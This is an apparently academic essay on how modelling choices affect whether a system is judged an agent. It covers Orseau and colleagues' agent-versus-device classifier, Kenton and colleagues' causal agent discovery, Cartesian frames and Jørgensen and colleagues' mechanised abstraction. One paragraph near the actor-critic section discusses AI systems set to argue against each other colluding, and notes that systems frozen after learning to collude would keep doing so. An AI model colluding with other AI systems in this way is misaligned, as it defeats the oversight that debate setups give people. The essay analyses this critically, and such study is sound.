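This is more than one half whenever q is more than one half. An experimenter could try a thousand values between 0.51 and 1 without getting any response, but a single value below 0.5 would produce one. Whether the experimenter sees a response therefore depends on the range of the settings, and splitting a narrow range more finely does not help.

A careless mouse is easier to detect than a perfect one. Suppose the mouse picks each direction with a probability proportional to exp(5 × its chance of success), as in the rule of MacDermott and colleagues. It goes right 88 per cent of the time when q is 0.9 and 62 per cent of the time when q is 0.6. An experimenter who watched enough runs would notice the change. With these two settings, the procedure would detect that the careless mouse responds to the cheese but would miss that the perfect mouse does too.

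Kenton and colleagues are right to require interventions that change the agent's best policy, but an experimenter who doesn't yet know whether a system wants anything can't work out which interventions those are.

Allowing more interventions can also stop a variable from counting as a decision. Suppose a weather service retrains its forecasting program every year on recent records, so the program changes when the climate does, and farmers act on the forecasts. To find out whether the program changes for the sake of what the farmers do, an experimenter would have to stop the forecasts from influencing anyone. If the experimenter can't do that, the terminal label stays on the arrow between the climate and the program, and the forecast counts as a decision. If they can, they will see that the program still changes with the climate, so the label is removed and the forecast no longer counts as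 a decision.

### The triangle in the corridor

Orseau and colleagues didn't vary the inputs that their device hypotheses could use, but a new example shows how much they matter. Suppose the triangle is already moving right along a corridor and makes 30 more moves in that direction. The magenta balloon lies ahead, the other three balloons lie behind, and the next cell is empty before each move.

At each step, exactly one of the four moves is best for reaching the magenta balloon, and the triangle always makes it. After averaging over all error rates, the magenta goal gives this path a probability of 1/31. That goal has a prior weight of one quarter, and the other goals contribute almost nothing because every move leads away from them. The agent mixture therefore gives the path a probability of about

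1/4 × 1/31 = 1/124.

For the devices, all 30 moves happen in the same context, where the last move was "right" and the cell ahead is empty. The device mixture's probabilities for these moves rise from 1/4 to 30/33, and their product is 1/5456. The odds are 44 to 1 in favour of an agent.

Letting the device hypotheses use the triangle's position as well lowers the probability that the device mixture gives the path, even though a device that uses position can still do everything it could do before. The mixture counts past moves separately for each context, and the triangle visits each position only once, so the mixture never has earlier moves to base a prediction on. It therefore gives each of the 30 moves a probability of 1/4. The path's probability falls to 4^−30, about one in a billion billion, and the odds in favour of an agent rise to about 9 quadrillion to 1. The table also shows some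 steps in between.

| What the device hypotheses know about position | Contexts | Device mixture | Odds for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 in 5,456 | 44 to 1 |
| Which half of the corridor | 2 | 1 in 670,000 | 5,400 to 1 |
| Which third | 3 | 1 in 23 million | 190,000 to 1 |
| Which sixth | 6 | 1 in 31 billion | 250 million to 1 |
| The exact cell | 30 | 1 in 1.2 billion billion | 9 quadrillion to 1 |

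The triangle makes exactly the same moves in every row.

In other cases, more detail helps the device hypotheses. Suppose the triangle goes round a circuit with two junctions that look the same, and it always turns up at one and down at the other. A device mixture without positions can only learn that the two turns are equally common. After ten laps, it gives the 20 turns a probability of about 1 in 330 million. A mixture that uses positions gives them about 1 in 82,000, which is about 4,000 times higher. Splitting a context helps the device hypotheses if the system behaves differently in the two parts and returns to them often enough for the mixture to learn the difference.

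In the extreme case, the modeller includes the number of the current step among the inputs. No context then repeats, so the device mixture gives every move a probability of 1/4 whatever the triangle does. The table below applies this to three of the paths that Orseau and colleagues tested.

| Path | Steps | Odds with the original inputs | Odds with the step number added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 25 | 290 million to 1 for a device | 17 to 1 for a device |
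| Slow route to the blue balloon | 66 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent | 280 million to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves | 100 | 12 to 1 for a device | 240 to 1 for a device |

All three verdicts stay the same, but the reason for the first one changes. The original verdict was "device" because the device mixture learned the circle. With the step number added, the mixture learns nothing and predicts at chance, and the verdict is still "device" only because the four goals predict the circle worse than chance. The classifier now compares goals with chance, as MacDermott and colleagues' measure does.

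### Recording which foot

Splitting the outputs can reverse the verdict. Suppose an animal replaces the triangle, and the modeller records which foot it uses for each step. There are now eight possible moves, one for each foot in each of the four directions. The animal walks along the same corridor for 30 steps, alternating feet.

An agent whose goal is to reach the balloon has no reason to prefer either foot, so two moves tie for best at every step and the agent mixture divides the probability between them. Over 30 steps, this lowers the probability it gives the path by a factor of 2^30, about a billion, to about 1 in 133 billion.

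The device hypotheses do better because they use the last move. The animal always alternates left-footed and right-footed steps, which gives two contexts with 15 visits each. With eight possible moves, the device mixture gives the 15 identical moves in each context a probability of 1/170,544, and the whole path about 1 in 29 billion. The odds are now 4.6 to 1 in favour of a device. The probability that the animal is an agent has fallen from 0.98 to 0.18, although it walks to the balloon exactly as before.

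This verdict is defensible, since alternating one's feet is a reflex. But the modeller may have wanted to know whether the animal was going somewhere, and the classifier gives one answer for the whole record, in which the feet count for as much as the direction. One could add agents that choose a direction to suit their goal and a foot out of habit. If the agent mixture learned the next foot from the last one, it would give the path a probability of 1/31,744, and the odds would be about 900,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. An agent of this kind seems the best description of the animal, but, as with changes of goal, the modeller has to think of including it.

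A modeller who isn't sure whether position matters in the corridor can protect the classifier against useless detail more systematically, by giving half the weight to a device mixture that uses position and half to one that doesn't. The combined mixture gives the path a probability of at least half of 1/5456, so the odds for an agent can't exceed about 88 to 1. Orseau and colleagues describe the limiting case, a mixture of all computable devices in which each extra bit of description halves a device's weight. "Always go right" has a short description however detailed the inputs are, so it keeps a substantial weight. This mixture ignores limits on computing power, and its weights depend on the choice of programming language. It also wouldn't solve the problem of the feet, because the animal's gait is a real pattern that a device hypothesis can predict but the modeller's goals can't.

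### Control in coarse and fine worlds

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* criticises traditional models of agency for assuming one way of dividing the world into variables and not letting the modeller switch to another. In the theory of Cartesian frames, switching is a mathematical operation. Let W be a set of fine worlds, V a set of coarse worlds, and p the function that takes each fine world to its coarse description. The modeller coarsens a frame by replacing every entry w in its matrix with p(w). The options and states stay the same, though some may become duplicates.

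A fact in the coarse description is a set T of coarse worlds. Its counterpart in the fine description is the set S of all fine worlds that p maps into T. For example, if T is the fact that someone has an umbrella, S contains every fine world in which she has one.

*Functors and Coarse Worlds* states that an agent controls S in the fine frame exactly when it controls T in the coarse frame. The proof follows from the definition of control, which requires one option that guarantees a fact and another that rules it out:

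1. An entry w belongs to S exactly when p(w) belongs to T.
2. A row of the fine matrix therefore lies entirely inside S exactly when the same row of the coarse matrix lies entirely inside T. The agent can ensure S exactly when it can ensure T.
3. In the same way, a row lies entirely outside S exactly when its coarse version lies entirely outside T. The agent can prevent S exactly when it can prevent T.

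If the person controls whether she has an umbrella, she still controls it when the modeller also records her socks or her thoughts. She may also turn out to control more, because the finer worlds include facts that the coarse ones leave out, such as the colour she is thinking about.

The result applies only if the modeller describes the same outcomes more fully, not if a closer look shows that the coarse matrix was wrong. Suppose the column for rain covers both drizzle and a gale that destroys any umbrella. If the modeller splits it in two, the agent has no umbrella in any world in the gale column. None of her options then ensures that she has one, so she no longer controls whether she does, just as she lost control when Garrabrant added a meteor. People often refine a model because they suspect it has left out something of this kind, and the result doesn't guarantee that the verdict will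 stay the same in those cases.

### Checking the forecast

For observation, the theorem holds in only one direction. If an agent can observe S in the fine frame, it can observe T in the coarse frame. To observe S, the agent needs, for any two options a and b, an option c that copies a inside S and b outside it. Identical fine worlds have the same coarse description, so c still copies a inside T and b outside it in the coarse frame. The reverse can fail because different fine worlds may also have the same coarse description, so an option can copy another in the coarse frame without copying it in the fine one.

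The example in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* is an AI that must say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking and stay cool. It can also waste energy and then give one of those fixed answers. The AI can observe whether the number is prime if the worlds record only the number and whether the answer was right, but not if they also record its temperature. It would then need an option that stays cool while saying "prime" for prime numbers and "not prime" for the others, and it has no such option because it can't get every answer right without doing the work.

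The person with the umbrella can lose the ability to observe the rain in the same way. Suppose the worlds also record whether she checked the forecast, and that the forecast is always right. She has six options.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry, without checking | umbrella, rain, unchecked | umbrella, sun, unchecked |
| Don't carry, without checking | no umbrella, rain, unchecked | no umbrella, sun, unchecked |
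| Check, and carry only in rain | umbrella, rain, checked | no umbrella, sun, checked |
| Check, and carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain, checked | umbrella, sun, checked |
| Check, and carry anyway | umbrella, rain, checked | umbrella, sun, checked |
| Check, and don't carry anyway | no umbrella, rain, checked | no umbrella, sun, checked |

If the modeller drops the word "checked" or "unchecked" from every entry, the two rows in which she always carries the umbrella become identical, as do the two in which she never carries it. Deleting the duplicates leaves her original four options, with which she controls the umbrella and observes the rain.

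In the finer frame she still controls the umbrella. But to observe the rain, she would need an option that matches "carry, without checking" when it rains and "don't carry, without checking" when it's sunny. That option would mean carrying an umbrella only on rainy days without ever looking at the forecast, and the table has no such row.

In Garrabrant's version of the example where the person must decide before she knows the weather, she observes only the set of all worlds and the empty set. By the same definition, the person who can check the forecast now also observes only those two trivial sets. This is strange, since checking the forecast is how she finds out about the rain.

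*Functors and Coarse Worlds* attributes this to a difference inside the agent between following a conditional plan and following a constant one. A coarse description doesn't track this difference, so the conditional plan can look the same as the constant one. On this reading, she can respond to the rain according to the coarse frame, but according to the fine frame she can't do so without having checked. Both claims are true, and they conflict only if we expect "observe" to mean the same thing in both frames.

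Some added variables do not change what the agent can observe. Suppose the modeller records the colour of the first bus to pass the agent's house, which she cannot affect. The bus has the same colour in any given state whichever option she takes, so two options that led to the same world before still do, and she can still observe the rain. Recording the forecast check can remove that ability because it separates options that used to have the same result in the same weather.

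She can also regain the observation by giving up the freedom not to check the forecast, which was what prevented it. If she commits to checking, four options remain, and every world in the table is now a "checked" one. She again has an option for every combination of a choice for rain and a choice for sun, so she can observe the rain.

The modeller can also externalise the choice of whether to check, which moves it into her environment. The remaining agent needs one plan for when she has checked and another for when she hasn't. This agent can observe the combined event "it is raining and she has checked", but not the rain itself, because no plan for the unchecked case depends on the weather. Coarsening the worlds does let her observe the rain itself. *Category-theory-first approaches*, a forum comment on the theory, uses the prime-number example to argue against unifying these two ways of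 gaining an observation, though it offers only "something suggestive of a negative result".

The option she ought to choose may change even when her control stays the same. In the coarse table, carrying the umbrella only in rain is the best plan for anyone who wants to stay dry and dislikes carrying things. In the finer table, this plan includes checking the forecast, and someone who finds that tiresome may do better to carry the umbrella every day. The statistician Leonard Savage called this the problem of small worlds. People make decisions using simplified models, and he asked what guarantees that the best act in such a model would also be best in a more detailed one. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that a precise way of moving between levels of description will help with this problem, but they don't claim to have solved it. She also can't use a frame without probabilities to weigh the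 trouble of checking against the chance of rain.

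## Treating several agents as one

A modeller can describe a system so coarsely that several agents become one. People do this when they say that a country wants lower tariffs or that a company is pursuing a new strategy. Such a model can be accurate even when a finer model of the same system contains two agents with different goals. But merging can also mislead by making a thermostat with a fixed rule appear to adapt.

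### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic systems are reinforcement learning programs that divide the choice of an action between two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version that acts only once. The actor's choice A affects a state S, which determines the reward R. The critic outputs Q, a list of its estimates for each action. The actor's utility Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which is highest when Y equals R.

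Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and the state is either good or bad. A good state brings a reward nine times in ten and a bad state once in ten. Action a produces the good state with probability 0.2, and action b with probability 0.7. An accurate critic's estimates are then

for a: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
for b: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

and the actor takes b. Now an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions. If the experimenter holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still takes b. If the critic can adapt, its estimates swap too, and the actor takes a.

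The procedure for finding decisions holds everything else fixed, so it finds that the critic's rule responds to how actions affect the state but the actor's rule doesn't. It returns a graph with two agents. The actor's utility increases with the critic's estimate and the critic's utility increases with that estimate's accuracy, so neither has the reward as its utility.

A modeller might think the actor is too simple to be an agent, since it only follows advice, and draw a graph in which the critic is the only agent and the actor's choice is a chance variable. Under the rule modellers use for graphs with one agent, the agent has a reason to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility. The critic's estimates affect its utility only through Y, and neither the state nor the reward lies on that path. The rule therefore implies that nothing in the system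 is trying to influence the reward.

Kenton and colleagues, who credit Paul Christiano with raising the problem, reject this conclusion because the system does try to influence the reward in an intuitive and practical sense. The graph is wrong because it treats the actor's rule as fixed, but that rule would change if the critic's did. The correct graph has two agents, so the criterion for single agents doesn't apply. A criterion for several agents would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and the critic.

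Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser graph, A → S → R, in which a single agent chooses the action and wants the reward. The state and the reward now lie on the path from the decision to the utility, so the single-agent rule gives the expected answer. They call this graph accurate but less detailed. But the mistaken graph also contains only one agent, and they give no general reason for accepting one graph and rejecting the other.

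### When a coarse model is faithful

Causal modellers already had a test, called causal abstraction, for systems without agents. An experimenter can intervene on the detailed system and then summarise the outcome, or summarise the intervention first and look up its effect in the coarse model. If the coarse model is faithful, both methods give the same result. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) introduced one version of this test, called "exact transformation".

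Suppose a room has two heaters, one of them broken. A coarse model that records only how many heaters are on can't predict whether the room will warm when one is on, because that depends on which one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) explains that no coarse model can be consistent with two detailed interventions that have different effects but the same coarse description.

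Researchers disagree about how strict the test should be. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes exact transformations as "arguably too flexible" and uses one of several narrower definitions from *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). But *Abstracting Causal Models* also argues that the weaker definitions suit some applications better.

Jørgensen and colleagues extend the test to models that contain agents. They ask only whether treating a group as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does, whereas philosophers who write about collective agency often ask whether the group's members share intentions.

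Their definition of an agent uses a rationality relation, a concept from *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. For every setting of the other mechanisms, the relation lists the decision rules that an agent with a given utility function might adopt. Under best response, these are the rules with the highest expected utility when the other mechanisms are held fixed. A modeller can represent limited rationality by allowing more rules. A mechanism is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if the rule it adopts is always on the list.

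An agent is non-trivial only if the probabilities of its variable's values, given that variable's direct causes, differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This condition allows adaptation without a purpose, because any mechanism that adapts is a non-trivial agent relative to a constant utility function. The click predictor in the content recommender qualifies, although Kenton and colleagues' procedure doesn't label its output as a decision.

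To connect a detailed model to a coarse one, Jørgensen and colleagues require three things:

- An alignment gives each coarse variable its own set of detailed variables. The sets don't overlap, and the modeller may leave some detailed variables out altogether.
- A value map for each coarse variable translates the values of its detailed variables into a single coarse value.
- An intervention map for each coarse mechanism translates settings of the corresponding detailed mechanisms. It may leave some settings untranslated.

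The coarse model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if the two agree on the probabilities of the coarse variables, both without intervention and under every intervention that has a translation. If a game has several equilibria, the two models must give the same set of predictions. The abstraction is strong if every setting of a coarse mechanism is the translation of at least one detailed setting.

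### One agent that seeks reward

For the actor-critic system, Jørgensen and colleagues keep the action, state and reward, and leave out the critic's estimates and both utilities. Each remaining value and intervention translates into itself. In the detailed model, the critic works out the expected reward of each action and the actor picks the action with the higher estimate. In the coarse model, a single agent compares the same two expected rewards. Both models therefore predict the same action whatever the experimenter does to the state and reward. For instance, when the effects of the actions are reversed, both predict action a.

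Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction and that its agent best responds to the reward. The agent's goal is new, since neither the actor nor the critic had the reward as its utility. This goal appears because the coarse model omits the critic, so an experimenter using it cannot hold the critic fixed. The critic still adapts, which makes the choice of action seem to respond directly to changes in the state and the reward, much as omitting the blueprint made the thermometer seem to respond directly to the temperature scale.

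The same condition explains what is wrong with the mistaken graph. If the actor's rule were fixed, the actor would keep taking b after the experimenter swapped the effects of the actions. The real system switches to a, so the graph wrongly predicts the result of an intervention that it can describe.

The coarse model also gives wrong predictions if somebody tampers with the critic. If an engineer rigged the critic's estimates to favour a, the actor would take a even when b brought more reward. This doesn't count against the abstraction, because an intervention on the critic has no equivalent in the coarse model. The coarse model is faithful only for experiments that leave the critic working normally.

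### Whether merging can create an agent

The actor and the critic both adapt in the detailed model. Jørgensen and colleagues also ask whether an agent could appear in the coarse model when none of the parts merged into it adapts. Their Proposition 16 rules this out under three conditions:

1. The coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one.
2. The value map for the coarse variable's direct causes is injective, meaning that it never gives two different detailed settings the same coarse value.
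3. Every detailed mechanism that the modeller merges into the coarse variable's mechanism is independent, meaning that it has the same setting whatever the other mechanisms are.

If the parts follow fixed rules, the whole doesn't adapt either, so the coarse variable's mechanism is at most a trivial agent, whichever utility function and rationality relation the modeller tries.

The proof compares any two settings of the other coarse mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each can be produced by an intervention on the detailed model. The merged parts respond to their inputs in the same way under both interventions. Because the value map is injective, knowing the coarse inputs amounts to knowing the detailed ones, so the coarse variable also responds to its inputs in the same way. The two models agree, so this holds in the coarse model too, and the variable's mechanism behaves the same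 under every setting of the others.

The condition on the value map matters. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on only when the room is freezing, and a modeller merges "freezing" and "cool" into "cold". The table shows how many hours out of every hundred the room spends at each temperature in two climates.

| Climate | Freezing | Cool | Warm | Share of cold hours with the heating on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
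| Harsh | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83 per cent |
| Mild | 10 | 30 | 60 | 25 per cent |

The thermostat follows the same rule in both climates. But in the coarse model its response to cold changes with the climate, so it meets the definition of a non-trivial agent. A modeller can therefore create an apparent agent by merging inputs that a fixed rule treats differently.

The link between the climate and the heating exists in both models. The only difference is that it appears as a response to an input in the detailed model and as a change of rule in the coarse one. This fits a general result that Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani prove in *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures* (2026). For their own kind of abstraction, if one thing depends causally on another in the coarse model, there is a causal dependency in the detailed model as well.

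The proposition also requires the coarse model to keep every variable that the merged parts take as input, though its statement omits this condition. Suppose the actor has a fixed program that reads the critic's estimates each time and takes the action with the highest one, so its mechanism is independent. If the modeller leaves out the critic, the action has no direct causes in the coarse model, and the condition on the value map holds trivially. All three stated conditions are met, yet the coarse agent switches from b to a when the effects of the actions are swapped. The proof fails where it claims that the merged parts respond to their inputs in the same way, because one of those inputs is missing from the model. Here too, the adaptation comes from a part that was already adapting, in this case the critic.

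Jørgensen and colleagues are interested in such results partly because several simple AI systems might together form an agent that nobody intended. They suggest that the proposition could help show that AI systems set to argue against each other are not colluding. The assurance would be limited. If the systems are still learning from each other, their mechanisms aren't independent and the proposition doesn't apply. If their developers have frozen them, it may apply, but it would show only that the pair won't adapt its joint rule. Two systems that had learned to collude before the freeze would keep colluding by a fixed rule.

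### Five countries and a thousand voters

An abstraction is often only approximate, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how nearly a group behaves like one agent. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d vary from person to person. A citizen thus gains from some pollution at home and loses from pollution in the world as a whole. The experimenters intervene by lowering a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, every citizen is a player, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

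The coarse model has five players, one for each country. A country's utility has the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. In equilibrium its pollution is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

Jørgensen and colleagues first estimate each country's D/B from runs in which they change preferences only in the other countries. They assume that an intervention on a country's citizens changes A/B but not D/B. Then they train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into each country's A/B. They test it on 500 new interventions, measuring the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. They compare it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution that would occur without any intervention.

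They compare three ways of voting:

- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the pollution that maximises their total utility.
- Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- Under random dictatorship, a citizen picked at random decides for the country.

| Voting mechanism | Error of the model with five agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
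|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0 per cent |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6 per cent |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3 per cent |

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that collective agency is a good model of countries that use VCG or median voting. The VCG result is mainly a check on the method, because the citizens' total utility has the same form as the country's utility. The coarse model is therefore an exact abstraction, and the remaining error comes from the fitting. Median voting is more informative because a single utility function may not fit exactly. The country pollutes as much as its median voter would like, but a change abroad can make a different citizen the median voter.

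The low score for random dictatorship is harder to interpret, because much of the error comes from the random choice of dictator. The network predicts one level of pollution for each intervention, but the actual level depends on which citizen is picked. That error doesn't show that the country fails to act like an agent once it has a dictator. A country with the same dictator every time would fit the equation perfectly, because a citizen's utility has the same form as a country's.

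The high scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Rearranging the equilibrium equation gives

A/B = 2q + 2 × (D/B) × Q,

so for any levels of pollution at all, there are values of A/B that reproduce them. The network takes the interventions on all 1,000 citizens as input when it sets each country's value. With enough data, it could therefore match any voting rule that doesn't involve chance, whether or not the countries behaved like agents. The score mostly measures how easily the network learns the effects of an intervention.

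A stricter study would let a country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how one country reacts when preferences change in another, a question Jørgensen and colleagues hope such models will answer. Comparing the model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any agents, would also help. The existing study's baseline ignores the interventions, so beating it doesn't show that assuming agency improves prediction. Orseau and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, always compares agents with a rival explanation.

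### How the members choose

Whether two agents form a single agent can depend on how they reason about each other. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with two agents who have the same utility function. Their example can be retold as a story about two friends who each go to a café or a library and get the following shared payoff.

| | Second friend goes to the café | Second friend goes to the library |
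|---|---|---|
| First friend goes to the café | 1 | 0 |
| First friend goes to the library | 0 | 2 |

If each friend best responds to the other, there are two equilibria, one where both go to the library and one where both go to the café. The second is an equilibrium because neither friend would gain by switching to the library alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the library. The detailed model has two solutions and the coarse model has one, so the coarse model isn't a mechanised abstraction, and the friends don't count as one agent that best responds.

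Now suppose each friend chooses as a first mover, assuming the other will see the choice and respond to it. Each expects the other to follow them to the library, so both go there. The coarse model now gives the same prediction as the detailed one, so the friends count as one agent. This reasoning requires more than best response does, because each friend must know that the other is an agent and what the other wants. If two joint plans tie for best, the friends must also break the tie in the same way, or they may go to different places, each expecting the other to follow.

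By this standard, two agents count as one if they coordinate as well as a single agent would. A shared goal isn't enough, although Kenton and colleagues' procedure groups the human and the robot in the assistance game for that reason alone. A modeller who doesn't know how the agents reason has to assume a rationality relation before running the test, and the example shows that this assumption can determine the verdict.

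### Several faithful models of one system

When a coarse model passes the test, a modeller can use it without contradicting the detailed one. The detailed model of the actor-critic system contains two agents and the coarse model contains one, but both correctly predict what the system will do in the experiments they cover.

The test gives no way to choose between faithful models. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* states that "there is no such thing as a 'correct' model" and offers no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a given model. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise let the context determine which interventions a coarse model should translate. Someone who wants to forecast how an actor-critic system will act on its surroundings can use the one-agent model, but an engineer who suspects that the critic's estimates are biased needs the two-agent model.

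## Giving the modeller more predictive power

A modeller can get better at forecasting a system without changing any variables, by working out the physics of its parts or using a faster computer. If a system is an agent because goals help to predict it, then a woman might be an agent to her neighbours but not to someone who could calculate her every movement. Something like this happens in the classifier of Orseau and colleagues, where one good device hypothesis can lower the probability of agency from 0.98 to 0.07. It doesn't happen in the causal test, which depends on what a system would do, not on how anyone predicts it. In a Cartesian frame, a forecast makes a difference only if the modeller uses it to remove options.

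### Nozick's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the problem as an objection to Dennett. He imagined Martians so intelligent that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They follow every particle on Wall Street and can calculate days in advance how the Dow Jones index will close, without thinking of anyone as wanting or believing anything. If we count as believers only because the intentional stance is useful for predicting us, we seem not to be believers from the Martians' point of view.

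Dennett answers in *True Believers* that these Martians would miss something perfectly objective. A stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and the Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled and spoken in countless other ways, or a colleague could have made the call, without changing what the market did next. In all these cases somebody orders 500 shares, and a Martian who doesn't notice this has failed to see a real pattern.

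Dennett also imagines a prediction contest. A Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear her say that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after tracing everything that will happen on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house. The human's success would look like magic to an observer without the intentional stance.

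*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. One of its examples is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. A description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, but it must also list any dots that break the pattern. An efficient list of these exceptions takes about 430 bits if one dot in ten is wrong, and about 735 if one in four is wrong. If half the dots are wrong, the list takes more than 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

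He applies this criterion to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, comes on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's whole future without error, just as Nozick's Martians can predict ours. But the grid is big enough to hold a general-purpose computer that could run a chess program. Predicting the program's next move from the rule would mean updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who knew how to read the chess position off the grid could instead look for a good move and predict that the program will play it. This would take minutes, at some risk of error.

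A rough prediction method may still track a real pattern even when a more accurate method exists. Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, and expects to be wrong only one time in twenty. Brown may think his pattern is more real, but Jones calculates so much faster that he can place more bets and get just as rich. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better that we will stop explaining people by their beliefs. Dennett accepts that this might happen, but he thinks a neuron-level description might be too cumbersome to be worth using.

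This answer shows that the Martians' success does not count against the stockbroker's having beliefs, but it relies on a different criterion from the one Dennett used against the lectern. He rejected the lectern's supposed beliefs because they added nothing to what we could already predict. The Martians can already predict the stockbroker, so he would fail that criterion too. The criterion in *Real Patterns* compares a description with a dot-by-dot list, which is the same for every observer.

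However, a thermostat's switching and a lectern's staying put also have descriptions shorter than a list. Meeting the criterion shows that there is a pattern, but not that it is a pattern of beliefs and desires. Showing that requires comparing the intentional description with other short descriptions, and the result depends on what the modeller wants to describe. For a chess player built in the Game of Life, the rule and the starting grid reproduce every cell exactly, which no account of the player's aims could do. If the modeller wants only the moves, the player's aims and the rules of chess give a far shorter description than the rule and the grid.

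*Grokking the Intentional Stance* interprets Dennett as holding that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only an objective fact about how well the intentional stance works for a given observer. Dennett asked whether it wouldn't be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. The interpretation fits the classifier better than it fits Dennett's own view, because the classifier's verdict does depend on how clever the observer is.

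### A perfect device hypothesis

The effect can be large. For the triangle that made 30 moves along a corridor towards the magenta balloon, the agent mixture assigned the path a probability of 1/124 and the device mixture assigned it 1/5456, so the odds were 44 to 1 in favour of an agent.

Suppose that, before the triangle sets off, an engineer suspects it contains a circuit that repeats the last move whenever the way ahead is clear. She gives this hypothesis a prior weight of 1/10 and leaves 9/10 for the old device mixture. The new hypothesis predicts all 30 moves with certainty, so the device mixture now gives the path a probability of

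1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/5456 ≈ 0.100.

That is about 12 times the agent mixture's 1/124, so the odds are now about 12 to 1 against agency, even though the variables and the moves are the same as before. Any prior weight above about 1/127 would have turned the odds against agency.

If the engineer had thought of an exact hypothesis only after seeing the path, she could not have justified giving it so much weight, because she could have made one up for any of the 4^30 paths the triangle might have taken. But an engineer who has seen the circuit diagrams of similar triangles might reasonably start with a weight of 1/10.

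The engineer has also improved only one side of the comparison. Suppose she adds an agent hypothesis too, again with a weight of 1/10, in which the triangle wants the magenta balloon and never makes a mistake. The agent mixture then gives the path a probability of about 0.107, and the odds return to almost even, at 1.07 to 1 in favour of an agent. The verdict depends on which hypotheses the modeller thinks to include, as it did when Orseau and colleagues let the triangle change its goal.

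Nozick's Martian is the extreme case. His physics gives a probability of 1 to whatever the triangle does, so D = 1. Since G can't be greater than 1, the probability of agency, G/(G + D), can't be greater than one half. The same would be true if he applied the classifier to a human being.

### A ceiling on the probability of agency

The probability has an upper limit even if the modeller lacks perfect physics. In the mixture of all computable devices, a device with an ℓ-bit description has a weight of 2^−ℓ. Orseau and colleagues point out that this mixture contains an interpreter for agents, a program that takes the description of a goal, works out the best actions and performs them. Suppose the interpreter adds c bits to the description of any goal. An agent whose goal takes ℓ bits to describe then has a weight of 2^−ℓ among the agents, and the device that simulates it has a weight of 2^−(ℓ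 + c) among the devices.

Adding up over all goals gives D ≥ 2^−c × G for any record. It follows that

P(agent) = G / (G + D) ≤ G / (G + 2^−c × G) = 1 / (1 + 2^−c).

| Cost of simulating an agent, c | Highest possible probability of agency | Highest possible odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.667 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 bits | 0.889 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 bits | 0.999 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 20 bits | 0.999999 | about a million to 1 |

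The formula doesn't include the record's length, so the ceiling remains no matter how long the modeller watches. With the gridworld's reflex tables and four balloons, however, the odds for an agent can grow without limit.

The ceiling exists because a device that plans behaves exactly like the agent it simulates. The modeller could not tell them apart from any record, so the odds between them stay where the modeller set them at the start. The value of c depends on the programming language in which the modeller writes the hypotheses. If the language has a built-in command for planning, c may be only one or two bits, and even the most purposeful behaviour leaves the modeller far from certain. If planning takes a thousand bits to describe, the ceiling is so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference.

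The probability of agency can also have a lower limit. In the general definition that Orseau and colleagues use, a utility function may depend on the system's own outputs, so for any deterministic device the modeller can write a goal that gives a reward of 1 whenever the system does what that device would have done. If this adds k bits to the device's description, the device mixture contains only deterministic devices and the agents never make mistakes, then G ≥ 2^−k × D, and the probability of agency can't fall below 1/(1 + 2^k). If c and k are both 10, the probability always stays between 0.001 and 0.999. If both are 1, it stays between one third and two thirds, so no behaviour could settle whether the system is an agent.

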